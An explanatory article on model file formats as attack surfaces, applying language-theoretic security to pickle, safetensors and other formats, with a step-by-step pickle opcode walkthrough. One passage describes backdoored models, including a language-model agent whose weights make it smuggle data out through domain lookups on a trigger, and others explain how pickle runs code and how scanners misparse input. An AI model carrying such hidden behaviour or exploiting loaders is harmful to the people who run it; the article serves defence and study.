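# Model weight formats as attack surfaces, seen through parser security theory

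## What a model file contains and why loading one can be dangerous

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Training costs far more than copying the result, so developers often publish trained models as files for other people to download. A program called a loader reads the files and builds the model in memory. Several common file formats let a file's author choose code that the loader will run. Others hold only data, but a specially written file can still trigger a bug in the loader.

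A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed it input. For anyone who uses models from strangers, the loader is one of those points. Programs that read documents, images and network messages face the same problem. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, holds that programs should accept only simple inputs that can be fully checked. Some model formats come close to that standard, while others fall far short of it.

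### What travels when someone shares a model

People share trained models mostly through model hubs, websites that host them for download. The largest, Hugging Face, keeps each model in a repository, which its *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder that can contain any files. A user who downloads a model therefore usually receives a folder with other files besides the weights, which take up the most space.

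A model file stores weights as tensors, multi-dimensional arrays of numbers, each with a name that identifies its place in the model. Hugging Face's *Models* page lists Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model from Alibaba, at about 28 billion weights, which take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody can tell what the numbers do by reading through such a file.

The numbers also do nothing without the architecture, the sequence of operations that combines the tensors with an input to produce an output. Some files describe the architecture. For others, the loader takes it from a software library on the user's machine, using a small configuration file that gives the architecture's name and layer sizes. A language model also needs a tokenizer, the table and rules that split text into numbered pieces. A model built for conversation usually has a chat template as well, a short program, most often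 written in the template language Jinja, that turns a conversation into the single text the model receives.

Some repositories also hold Python code because a configuration file can't fully describe every model, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Early neural networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full, but a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions must either ship the code or leave every user to write it again. People also share adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model and come with their own configuration file.

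Any of these parts can do damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter changes how a model behaves without changing the base weights. An altered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split before the model receives them. Checking only the weight file can miss both attacks.

### From memory to file and back

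A model in use is a structure of linked objects in a computer's memory. Serialization converts those objects into a stream of bytes that can be stored in a file, and deserialization rebuilds them from the bytes. The danger of loading a file depends on how much its contents can control the rebuilding.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) sorts the formats of five popular machine learning frameworks by two properties. The first is whether a format is self-contained. A self-contained format holds everything the loader needs to restore the model with one command, while other formats hold only weights or only a configuration, and the user must supply the rest. The second property is whether a format is data-based, describing the model in something like JSON (a plain text notation for structured data), or code-based, storing the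 model's code objects directly.

Python's pickle is the most important code-based format here because PyTorch, a widely used framework, builds its files on it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loading of a PyTorch file into three steps. First, the framework finds the pickle stream inside the file, which may be a ZIP or TAR archive. Next, the pickle virtual machine, an interpreter within Python, executes the stream's instructions in order. Finally, the objects that remain make up the model. Python's documentation has long warned about the second step: "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source."

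Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month each. They found files that depend on pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### The threat model

In this threat model, the attacker writes the file, and the victim only downloads and loads it. Digregorio and colleagues assume the attacker's goal is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. Code that runs during loading has the same rights as any other program the victim starts, so it can read the victim's files or open a connection through which the attacker issues commands. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research that found malicious pickle-based models on public hubs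 opening such connections and stealing credentials.

The file can reach the victim by several routes. In the simplest one that Siddiq and colleagues describe, an attacker copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and uploads the result as an improved version. A more patient attacker hijacks a respected publisher's account and replaces the real model. Attackers can also tamper with a file in transit, on a mirror site or in the folder where the victim's computer keeps earlier downloads. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of a file, reveals this tampering if the user has the genuine fingerprint from a source the attacker does not control. It does not help against a hijacked account, since the attacker can publish a new fingerprint along with the new file. A well-meaning publisher with little security training can also ship careless code, which somebody else may exploit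 later.

Model hubs are too large for people to review by hand. In autumn 2026, Hugging Face's model page listed 3,192,960 models. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the site had more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies when he announced that NVIDIA would buy it (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

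Downloads, however, are concentrated in a few repositories. Another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), gives Hugging Face's own figures from the summer: 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A popular publisher's account is therefore far more useful to an attacker than a new upload. Most models on the hub have also had very few users who might notice something wrong.

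Users seem to do little checking. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that a security database run by the company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one open-source project. They found no sign, in the recurring usage patterns they extracted from the code, that developers verified where a model came from or cleaned it before use. These figures measure exposure rather than infection, because scanners also flag harmless files and a flagged file can do harm only if someone loads it.

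### Three kinds of harm

In some formats, a file can specify a function for the loader to call. An attacker who uses this feature doesn't exploit a mistake in the loader, which is working as designed. PyTorch's security policy tells users to treat PyTorch models as programs, and it says that the topics in its guidance on secure use do not count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. A file that abuses the feature therefore may not lead to a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed security flaw, and there may be no bug to fix. Protection has to come from restricting what the loader will run or from using a different format.

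The parser, the part of a loader that works out the structure of the bytes, can have exploitable bugs even if the file format itself is safe. For example, if a file gives a false size for a tensor and the parser doesn't check it, the parser may read or write memory outside the space it set aside. An attacker can sometimes use this error to take control of the program. *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* (Thoemmes, 2024), written for the security company Snyk, describes a past "directory traversal" flaw in the exchange format ONNX, where a file path leads a program out of the folder it should stay in. Developers can fix such flaws, but users who don't update remain exposed.

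Running code from a pickle file is a feature of pickle, but an application that accepts files from strangers and passes them to pickle has a vulnerability, and the application can get a CVE for it. Counting CVEs is therefore a poor way to find out which formats are dangerous. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 529 disclosed flaws in 77 software projects for building and running language models. It traced 54 of them to careless handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources, and the most common fault in that group was insecure deserialization while loading a model.

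**A valid file can contain a harmful model.** This is true even if the loader has no bugs. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could distribute an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) extends the idea to a language model agent whose weights lead it to smuggle data out through internet domain lookups. The paper argues that safer formats and file scanners address only what happens at load time and cannot detect such a model, because a conditional behaviour in the weights looks like any other ability until the trigger arrives. This seems right about formats, since a tensor of the correct shape is valid whatever the model computes with it. Testers can run the model in isolation, but they learn only how it responds to the inputs they try.

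Protect AI's database divides threats slightly differently, into deserialization threats, backdoors and "runtime" threats, which are unsafe operations that execute when the model computes an answer. Nguyen and colleagues adopt this division. Runtime threats are also code that runs by design, but after loading. The list omits parser bugs because it catalogues bad files, and a parser bug is a fault in the program that reads them.

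### What the main formats can express

The formats in the table differ mainly in how much a file can control the program that opens it. The entries for PyTorch, Keras, SavedModel and ONNX follow Digregorio and colleagues, and the one for TorchScript follows Thoemmes. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the layout of safetensors and GGUF's similar separation of metadata from numbers.

| Format | What the file holds | What it can express besides numbers |
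|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (.pt, .pth) | A pickle stream, usually in an archive, with weights or a whole model | Calls to any Python function, unless the loader restricts them |
| Keras (.keras) | A ZIP archive with a JSON description of the layers, plus weights | Standard layers, and "Lambda" layers that carry Python code, which the default safe mode should block |
| TorchScript | A ZIP archive with pickle files for the model's data and constants | Pickle instructions |
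| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | A folder with a graph of operations, weights and optional extra files | A program made of TensorFlow operations |
| ONNX | A graph of operations and its weights | Predefined mathematical operations, sometimes custom layers |
| GGUF | A single file with metadata, weights and usually a chat template | Settings, and a template that runs when the model is in use |
| safetensors | A JSON header followed by raw numbers | Names, shapes and descriptive notes, but no layers and no code |

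Published sources disagree about the safety of SavedModel, a format from Google's TensorFlow framework. Thoemmes lists it among the formats that cannot carry code-execution exploits in deserialization, and *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) calls it inherently more secure than pickle because it does not support running arbitrary Python directly. TensorFlow's developers write in their security policy that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code." These positions mostly agree if loading a model is distinguished from running it. Opening a SavedModel file does not execute a pickle stream, but the graph inside is a program, and some TensorFlow operations can read files and use the network. Since people load models in order to run them, the developers' warning is the better guide for users.

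Loading a model can be dangerous even when its format is data-based. Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws in loaders that are advertised as safe and restore complete models. They found six previously unreported flaws, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. Two of them became the first official CVEs against Keras's safe mode. They conclude that the choice of file format cannot by itself guarantee safe loading.

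A safetensors file cannot restore a model alone because it does not contain the code that defines the layers. If the user's library already supports the architecture, it supplies that code. Otherwise, the code often sits in the same repository as the weights, and the user must decide whether to run it. Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with such custom code across five model-sharing platforms.

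## How LangSec treats input as a language to be recognized

A loader must decide whether the bytes it receives form a valid model file and what they mean. Language-theoretic security treats this decision as a problem in formal language theory, the mathematics of sets of strings and the machines that can recognize them. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to develop the approach in 2009. Its founding statement is *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a December 2011 article they wrote with Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina of Dartmouth College, where much of the later research comes from. LangSec, the community that grew up around the idea, held its first workshop in 2014. The programme of its twelfth, LangSec (2026), includes papers on pickle files and on messages between AI agents.

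The 2011 article is about network software, but its argument applies to any program that reads structured bytes from a stranger.

### An exploit is a program written as input

In formal language theory, a language is simply a set of strings over some alphabet. For a file format, the alphabet is the 256 possible values of a byte, and the language is the set of all byte sequences that count as valid files. A recognizer is a program that accepts every member of the set and rejects everything else. (Theorists call such a program a decider, and they also use "recognizer" for programs that may run forever on an invalid input.)

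Sassaman and colleagues observe that every program with an input contains a recognizer, even if nobody meant to write one. If one function checks a length and another, much later, checks a file name, the two checks together determine which files the program accepts. Programmers write the rest of the program assuming that accepted input has certain properties. When the checks accept input without those properties, some of it will put the program into a state nobody planned, and further input can push it into others.

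An attacker chooses the input so that these unplanned steps together do something useful to them. For example, an overlong field might overwrite a neighbouring number that later determines where the program writes. The 2011 article therefore describes an exploit as a program, with the crafted input as its code and the target's bugs and ordinary features as its instructions. Hackers call the accidental computer that runs it a "weird machine".

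Sometimes the format itself supplies many of the instructions. TrueType font files contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters at different sizes. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes a memory error that let such a program alter the memory of the operating system kernel. Pickle goes further, since the format itself lets a file's author call a function of their choosing.

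If no algorithm can decide whether an input is valid, then no set of checks can match the programmer's assumptions, however carefully the checks are written and tested. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a system whose inputs are hard to parse cannot in practice be secure. How hard a language is to parse depends on its structure, and theorists had ranked languages by structure long before anyone applied the ranking to security.

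### The Chomsky hierarchy

The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed the ranking in the 1950s to describe human languages. Each class corresponds to the weakest kind of machine that can recognize its members. The table adds the deterministic context-free languages, which are important to LangSec. It draws on *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a survey by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith from the 2026 workshop.

| Class | Machine | Example | Can an algorithm always decide whether an input is valid? | Can an algorithm always decide whether two descriptions define the same language? |
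|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states and no other memory | Any number of a's | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | States and one stack, with no guessing | Correctly nested brackets, such as([]()) | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | States and one stack, with guessing | Palindromes, such as abba | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | A Turing machine with only as much memory as the input is long | Equal runs of a, b and c, such as aabbcc | Yes | No |
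| Recursively enumerable | A Turing machine with unlimited memory | Programs that eventually halt | No | No |

A machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep count of open brackets once there are too many of them. A stack solves this by giving the machine a pile of notes, of which it can read only the top one. The machine adds a note for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. To recognize palindromes, it must also guess where the middle is, because nothing in the string marks where to switch from storing letters to comparing them. A stack is not enough to check that a string like aabbcc has equal numbers of each letter, because the machine uses up its notes matching the b's to the a's and has none left to count the c's. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can read and write anywhere in its memory.

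*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011), an early LangSec paper, wrongly states that every unambiguous context-free grammar, meaning one that gives each string a single structure, is deterministic. Palindromes are a counterexample, because a simple grammar gives each of them exactly one structure, yet no deterministic stack machine can recognize the set of all palindromes. A designer who only removes ambiguity from a grammar may therefore still not have a deterministic one.

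### Whether an input is valid, and whether two parsers agree

The last two columns of the table cover different questions, which people sometimes confuse. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, Farrow (2020) recalled the claim in the early articles that any parser more complex than a stack machine will be vulnerable. A looser version is that everything above context-free is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every input in finite time.

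Validity is also decidable for context-sensitive languages. The machine that recognizes such a language has only as many memory cells as the input has symbols. With q internal states, g possible symbols per cell and n cells, it has at most q × n × gⁿ configurations. A program can work through all of them and stop, so it always reaches an answer, although the work can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) agree in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that validity is decidable for these languages. They object to such formats on practical grounds, because checking one element requires context from elsewhere in the input, and that context is often out of reach where the programmer needs it.

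Deciding whether two parsers accept the same language is harder, and for context-free languages in general it is undecidable. A tester can feed both parsers one string after another and will eventually find a difference if one exists. If the parsers are equivalent, though, the test runs forever, and no algorithm can confirm in every case that they are. Such an algorithm does exist for deterministic context-free languages, which is the main reason Momot and colleagues give for advising designers to stay within that class.

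A program that screens input for another program must let through only what the second program accepts. No algorithm can check this for every pair of languages, even if both are deterministic context-free, as Sassaman and colleagues note in their technical report. The problem is decidable for visibly pushdown languages, a narrower class in which each symbol by itself determines whether the machine adds an item to its stack, removes one or leaves the stack alone. If both languages sort their symbols in the same way, an algorithm can construct the set of strings that the screen accepts and the program rejects, then check that it is empty. According to Lucas and colleagues, JSON is a visibly pushdown language.

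### Minimal power and equivalent parsing

The 2011 article derives two design principles from this theory. One is to grant input minimal computational power. A format should need only the weakest machine that can do the job, and its parser should be no stronger than that machine. For example, if a format has no use for nested data, its specification should not allow nesting. This extends the security rule of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the rights it needs. Sassaman and colleagues count computing power as one of those rights, since an attacker who exploits the parser can use any power it has beyond what the format requires.

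The other principle is that programs which exchange data must parse it equivalently. When they interpret the same bytes differently, the mismatch is called a parser differential. The standard example comes from X.509, the format of the certificates browsers use to confirm which website they have reached. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a name and signs a certificate for it, and the browser later reads the name from that certificate. Some programs used a stored length to find the end of the name, while others stopped at the first zero byte. An attacker could therefore request a certificate for a name consisting of a bank's address, a zero byte and a domain the attacker owned. The authority read the whole name, which ended in the attacker's domain, and signed the certificate. A vulnerable browser stopped at the zero byte and accepted the certificate as the bank's.

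Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman demonstrated more than 20 disagreements of this sort between X.509 libraries. In another, a certificate listed several names, and OpenSSL returned only the first while Firefox accepted them all. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that each parser may look free of bugs when tested alone.

Comparing the languages would not have caught the zero-byte attack, because both programs accepted the same bytes as a valid certificate and differed only in how they interpreted its content. Lucas and colleagues therefore discuss a stronger requirement, structural equivalence, under which two parsers must also build the same structure from every input. This is decidable for all context-free grammars, even though plain equivalence is not. Structural equivalence still would not guarantee that the programs interpret a string the same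 way after parsing, and differences at that stage were part of the zero-byte problem.

ZIP archives, which also hold PyTorch models, have had similar problems. In the Android "Master Key" flaws, a Java program verified the signature on an app package and a C++ program installed the app, but the two read different contents from the same ZIP file. An attacker could get one app past the signature check and have the phone install another. Android's developers eventually used the same parser for both steps, according to Momot and colleagues.

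The principle also explains a weakness of security monitors. A monitor in front of a vulnerable program has to read the input exactly as that program will. In 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that attackers could craft network traffic that a monitor reassembled differently from the target. Sassaman and colleagues argue in their technical report that if a program's input language is undecidable, adding a monitor replaces the problem of deciding whether an input is valid with that of deciding whether the monitor and the program parse equivalently, which is also undecidable. Model scanners face the same difficulty, since they must read a pickle stream the way the loader will.

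### Full recognition before processing

LangSec also holds that a program should check the entire input against its grammar before acting on any part of it, a rule with the slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing!" LangSec's two-page summary recommends a design in which the recognizer either rejects the input or turns it into structured data, and the rest of the program works only with that data, not the raw bytes.

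Many programs instead contain a "shotgun parser", which scatters its checks through code that is already acting on the input. By the time a late check fails, the program has processed part of an invalid input, and its state is hard to predict. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL came from such inconsistent checking. A message contained two different length values, and the code checked one but used the other.

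Full recognition conflicts with Jon Postel's famous advice, in the TCP specification, to be conservative in what you send and "liberal in what you accept from others". This advice helped software from different makers work together. But programs that tolerate malformed input may each interpret it differently, so liberal acceptance tends to produce parser differentials.

The 2012 article by Sassaman and colleagues proposes a "patch" to the advice instead of rejecting it. They point out that an earlier version told programmers to accept faulty input where the meaning is still clear, which excludes ambiguous input. Their replacement begins "Be definite about what you accept" and asks programmers to generate the recognizer from a grammar. The new version still allows some tolerance. For example, a program can safely accept an unknown error code in a fixed-size field, because the code does not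 affect how the rest of the message parses.

### Why nobody can judge every program's effect

When an input contains instructions, a checker should ideally determine what they will do as well as whether they are well formed. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can determine in general what instructions will do. His theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

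No checker can always tell whether a program will ever open a network connection, because such a checker could also tell whether any program halts. For any program P, one can construct a new program that runs P without network access and then opens a connection. The new program opens a connection if and only if P halts, so checking it would reveal whether P halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The same argument applies to deleting a file or any other action.

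Momot and colleagues conclude that once a format embeds a general scripting language, nobody can detect malicious code in it with certainty. A PDF, for example, can contain JavaScript. A program can check the script's syntax, but Lucas and colleagues note that whether the script will run without error is undecidable.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about many programs or one that sometimes answers "unknown". The theorem also doesn't apply to languages too weak to express arbitrary programs, and LangSec recommends restricting the language to avoid this limit. In 2005, Patterson presented Dejector, a defence against SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into ordinary user input. Dejector starts from a set of queries that the application needs, cuts the SQL grammar down to the rules that produce them, and rejects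 any query that the smaller grammar cannot produce. The drawback, which Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the smaller grammar has to come from the exact version of the parser that the database uses.

The developers of the search engine Elasticsearch instead tried to filter a powerful language. They accepted user scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose language, and tried to remove the dangerous parts. The filter still allowed reflection, which lets a program look up and call parts of the system by name, so outsiders could run any code on the server.

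### Where the hierarchy misleads

Many binary formats store a block's length in front of its data, which places them above the context-free languages in the Chomsky hierarchy. In strings such as 3aaa, a number precedes that many letters. If the number is limited to 10, 100, 1000 and so on, each extra zero must make the block ten times longer. But any long enough string in a context-free language has one or two pieces that can be repeated together any number of times, and each repetition adds the same number of zeros and the same number of letters. The letters therefore can't increase tenfold with each zero, so the language is not context-free. Sassaman and colleagues advise in their patch that formats should be regular or at most context-free, without length fields.

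Yet a program can easily check such a string by reading the number and counting off that many letters. Lucas and colleagues describe the calc-regular languages, a class introduced in 2017 for this purpose, which adds lengths and repeat counts to regular expressions. A program can recognize these languages in time proportional to the length of the input. For context-free grammars in general, according to the survey, the time grows with the cube of the length. A format with length fields can therefore fall outside the context-free class and still take less time to check than some context-free languages.

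The survey also shows that real formats don't fit neatly into the ranking. PNG images fall outside the context-free class because of their length fields. ASN.1, the encoding that X.509 certificates use, is calc-regular. ZIP has redundant size fields and offsets that point backwards, and the survey leaves open whether it is context-sensitive. The survey places Protocol Buffers, Google's binary encoding, outside the context-free class, but Momot and colleagues list them among the formats that can stay within the deterministic part of it if designers avoid complex inner dependencies. Practical work has also had to go beyond the classic classes. According to LangSec, SafeDocs, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that grew out of LangSec, also needed type systems that can express relations between values.

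Length fields deserve some suspicion because programmers often fail to check them, even though the check is easy. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) examined ten flaws and exploits from the summer of 2020. One belonged to Ripple20, a set of flaws in networking code that runs in hundreds of millions of devices. The attacker supplied both a length and the data, and the code reserved memory according to the length, then copied in more data than that. A language's rank gives some warning of this danger but greatly exaggerates how hard it is to deal with.

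Real inputs are also finite. A block that follows a 32-bit length field can take only finitely many forms, and every finite language is regular. In principle, a program could check such a format by looking the input up in a table, but Lucas and colleagues point out that the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Likewise, only infinite languages can be undecidable. For actual files, the theorems are best read as a warning that no general and practical method of checking exists, not as proof that a particular file is impossible to check.

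### What correct parsing leaves unsolved

Sassaman and colleagues, who founded LangSec, wrote in 2011 that a correct parser would greatly reduce the attack surface but "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable". Several of the cases that Ali and colleagues studied support this. In one, a picture with valid colours could disable some Android phones when the owner set it as wallpaper. The phone's conversion of the colours to another scheme caused an overflow and a restart, after which the phone loaded the picture and restarted again. In such cases, developers must either repair the processing code or narrow the grammar to the inputs that the code can handle. Ali and colleagues add that LangSec cannot prevent some memory errors, such as the use of memory that the program has already released, unless invalid input triggers them.

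Memory-safe programming languages do not remove the need for input checking. Bratus told Farrow that such languages store unexpected input safely, but the program still acts on it. In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) criticizes much LangSec research for concentrating on parser bugs, although LangSec's analysis applies equally to injection flaws, in which a program forwards input to another system that misinterprets it.

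Momot and colleagues provide the best available estimate of what LangSec practice could prevent. They examined the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimate that a design following LangSec would have averted 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input instead of rejecting it. The 12 that LangSec would not have averted were mostly errors in cryptography or in the timing of concurrent operations.

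They did not attribute any of the 47 to an input language above the deterministic context-free class. In this library, then, the gains would have come mostly from checking input completely and rejecting what fails, and little from restricting the language class. But a survey of one library's flaws would tend to miss disagreements between libraries, which are the main reason for limiting complexity. The figure is also a judgement made in hindsight by people who developed the approach, and it covers a single project.

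Few projects have adopted LangSec, and nobody appears to have compared a project's flaw rates before and after adoption. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, developers had made little use of the approach and no study had examined how usable its tools were. At the 2026 workshop, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith of Dartmouth reported that full validation at every function boundary slows programs enough to deter adoption. They presented a method for finding which checks a program can safely omit.

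## How a pickle file runs code when it is loaded

Python's pickle format, on which PyTorch builds its model files, departs from most of what LangSec recommends. A pickle file holds instructions for building an object, whereas many formats describe the object itself. The pickle virtual machine executes these instructions and can import Python functions by name and call them. The danger is part of the design, because loading even a harmless file of weights requires this ability.

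### The machine and its instructions

Python's developers document the machine in the comments of pickletools, a module for inspecting pickle files. The machine reads instructions, called opcodes, from first to last, executes each one once and stops at the opcode STOP. It has no opcodes for loops, tests or arithmetic. Each opcode takes up one byte, and some have an argument in the bytes that follow.

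The machine stores objects in a stack and a memo. Most opcodes work on the top few objects of the stack. For example, to build the pair (2, 3), one opcode pushes 2, another pushes 3, and a third replaces both numbers with the pair. When the machine reaches STOP, the object on top of the stack is the result.

The memo is a numbered table of objects used again later in the file. One opcode stores the object on top of the stack in a slot, and another pushes the object in a slot back onto the stack. This preserves sharing. If a list contains the same object twice, the rebuilt list must too, rather than containing two equal copies. The memo also makes it possible to rebuild a list that contains itself.

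Dedicated opcodes build numbers, text, lists and Python's other basic types. For anything else, the machine relies on Python code outside it, which it reaches mainly through these opcodes:

| Opcode | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | A module name and an object name, written after the opcode | Imports the module if necessary and pushes the named function or class |
| STACK_GLOBAL | The same two names, taken from the stack | The same as GLOBAL |
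| REDUCE | A function and its arguments | Calls the function and pushes the result |
| NEWOBJ | A class and arguments | Creates an object of that class |
| BUILD | An object and its saved state | Calls the object's own method for restoring state, or copies the state into the object if it has no such method |
| BINPERSID | An identifier | Passes the identifier to a function in the loading program and pushes what it returns |

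*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) lists six of pickle's 68 opcodes as routes to code execution, including GLOBAL, REDUCE and NEWOBJ. The list is incomplete because it omits STACK_GLOBAL, which imports just as GLOBAL does, and BUILD, which can call a method.

A pickle file contains the names of functions and classes but not their code, so the module that defines them must already be on the computer that loads the file, as Python's *pickle* documentation explains. This requirement gives little protection, because Python comes with functions that run any text as a program, and the file can supply the text. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) warns that importing a module also runs code in it, so an import can do harm even if the file calls nothing in the module.

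### Rebuilding a small tensor

A tensor might have two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. PyTorch keeps its six numbers in one block of memory, called a storage, and separately records how to read the block as rows and columns. When a user saves the tensor, PyTorch writes the storage to a file of its own and writes a pickle that rebuilds the tensor around it.

*Loading Torch Model Details*, an online tutorial, goes through the bytes for a real language model's first tensor. The table below shows the same kinds of instruction for the small tensor, with the bottom of the stack on the left. It omits the opcodes that copy objects into the memo. "Rebuild" stands for the PyTorch function `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, S for the storage, H for an empty dictionary and T for the finished tensor.

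| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | The file gives its pickle version, 2 | (empty) |
| GLOBAL | The machine imports PyTorch's rebuild function | rebuild |
| MARK | A marker shows where the function's arguments begin | rebuild, mark |
| MARK | A second marker shows where the storage's identifier begins | rebuild, mark, mark |
| BINUNICODE | The machine pushes a piece of text | rebuild, mark, mark, "storage" |
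| GLOBAL | The machine imports the class for 32-bit storage | rebuild, mark, mark, "storage", FloatStorage |
| BINUNICODE, twice | The machine pushes a file name and a device name | rebuild, mark, mark, "storage", FloatStorage, "0", "cpu" |
| BININT1 | The machine pushes the count of numbers | rebuild, mark, mark, "storage", FloatStorage, "0", "cpu", 6 |
| TUPLE | Everything above the top marker becomes one object | rebuild, mark, ("storage", FloatStorage, "0", "cpu", 6) |
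| BINPERSID | PyTorch finds the storage and returns it | rebuild, mark, S |
| BININT1 | The machine pushes the starting position | rebuild, mark, S, 0 |
| BININT1, twice, then TUPLE2 | The machine builds the tensor's size | rebuild, mark, S, 0, (2, 3) |
| BININT1, twice, then TUPLE2 | The machine builds the step sizes | rebuild, mark, S, 0, (2, 3), (3, 1) |
| NEWFALSE | The machine pushes a setting used in training | rebuild, mark, S, 0, (2, 3), (3, 1), False |
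| GLOBAL | The machine imports a dictionary class | rebuild, mark, S, 0, (2, 3), (3, 1), False, OrderedDict |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | The machine pushes an empty list of arguments | rebuild, mark, S, 0, (2, 3), (3, 1), False, OrderedDict, |
| REDUCE | The machine calls the class to create an empty dictionary | rebuild, mark, S, 0, (2, 3), (3, 1), False, H |
| TUPLE | Everything above the marker becomes one list of arguments | rebuild, (S, 0, (2, 3), (3, 1), False, H) |
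| REDUCE | The machine calls the rebuild function | T |
| STOP | The machine returns the tensor | (empty) |

The step sizes (3, 1) mean that moving down one row moves three positions ahead in the storage, and moving right one column moves one position ahead. Counting from zero, the number in row i and column j is at position 0 + 3i + j. In PyTorch's source code, the rebuild function only creates an empty tensor and attaches the storage to it with the given starting position, size and steps.

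The empty dictionary takes the place of hooks, which are functions that users can attach to a tensor for training. According to a comment in PyTorch's code, passing `None` instead triggers a known bug, so loading any such file imports a second module and makes an extra call.

A pickle file with six harmless numbers needs three imports, two calls, and a request to the loading program for the storage. A malicious file can use the same opcodes with different names and arguments. Unless the loading program restricts imports, Python imports whatever class or function the file names.

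A real model file repeats the pattern for each tensor. The file in the tutorial rebuilds 291 tensors and stores 2,334 objects in the memo. Later tensors can reuse the rebuild function from the memo without importing it again.

### How a class chooses its own reconstruction

PyTorch could choose the rebuild function because pickle lets any class decide how Python rebuilds its objects. A programmer does this by giving the class a `__reduce__` method, which Python runs when it saves an object. The method returns a function and its arguments, and can also return saved state, items to put in a list or dictionary, and a function for restoring the state. Python writes the rebuild function's name and arguments to the file, and pickle's virtual machine calls that function when someone loads the file.

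*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small machine learning library whose tensor class specifies a function that reads weights from a file, so loading the pickle opens the file named in it. Python's documentation gives a similar example, a text reader that, when unpickled, reopens its file and reads forward to the line where it stopped. Because ordinary pickles can access files in this way, a tool cannot treat every file access during loading as a sign of an attack.

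Many classes need no special method, because by default Python creates an object without running the class's usual setup code and then restores the saved attributes. Either way, the computer that saves the object determines how to rebuild it, and the file records only the resulting instructions. The loading program cannot distinguish instructions produced by a class from bytes that somebody wrote directly.

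### The PyTorch archive

Since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved files as uncompressed ZIP archives by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists their contents:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| data.pkl | The pickle for the saved object, without its storages |
| byteorder | The order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of each number |
| data/0, data/1 and so on | The raw numbers, with one file for each storage |
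| version | A version number for the loader |

Pickle has no built-in way to find the storages, so PyTorch's own code uses the identifier in the worked example to find data/0 and fetch its bytes. PyTorch pads the archive so that each file inside starts at a multiple of 64 bytes. The loader can map the numbers into memory and read them from disk only when a program needs them.

Keeping storages separate also saves space when tensors share numbers. If a user saves together a tensor of the numbers 1 to 9 and a view of its even values, PyTorch writes one storage, and after loading, a change to one tensor still affects the other. But saving a view of the first five values of a 999-value tensor writes all 999 to the file, so a publisher can release the other 994 by accident.

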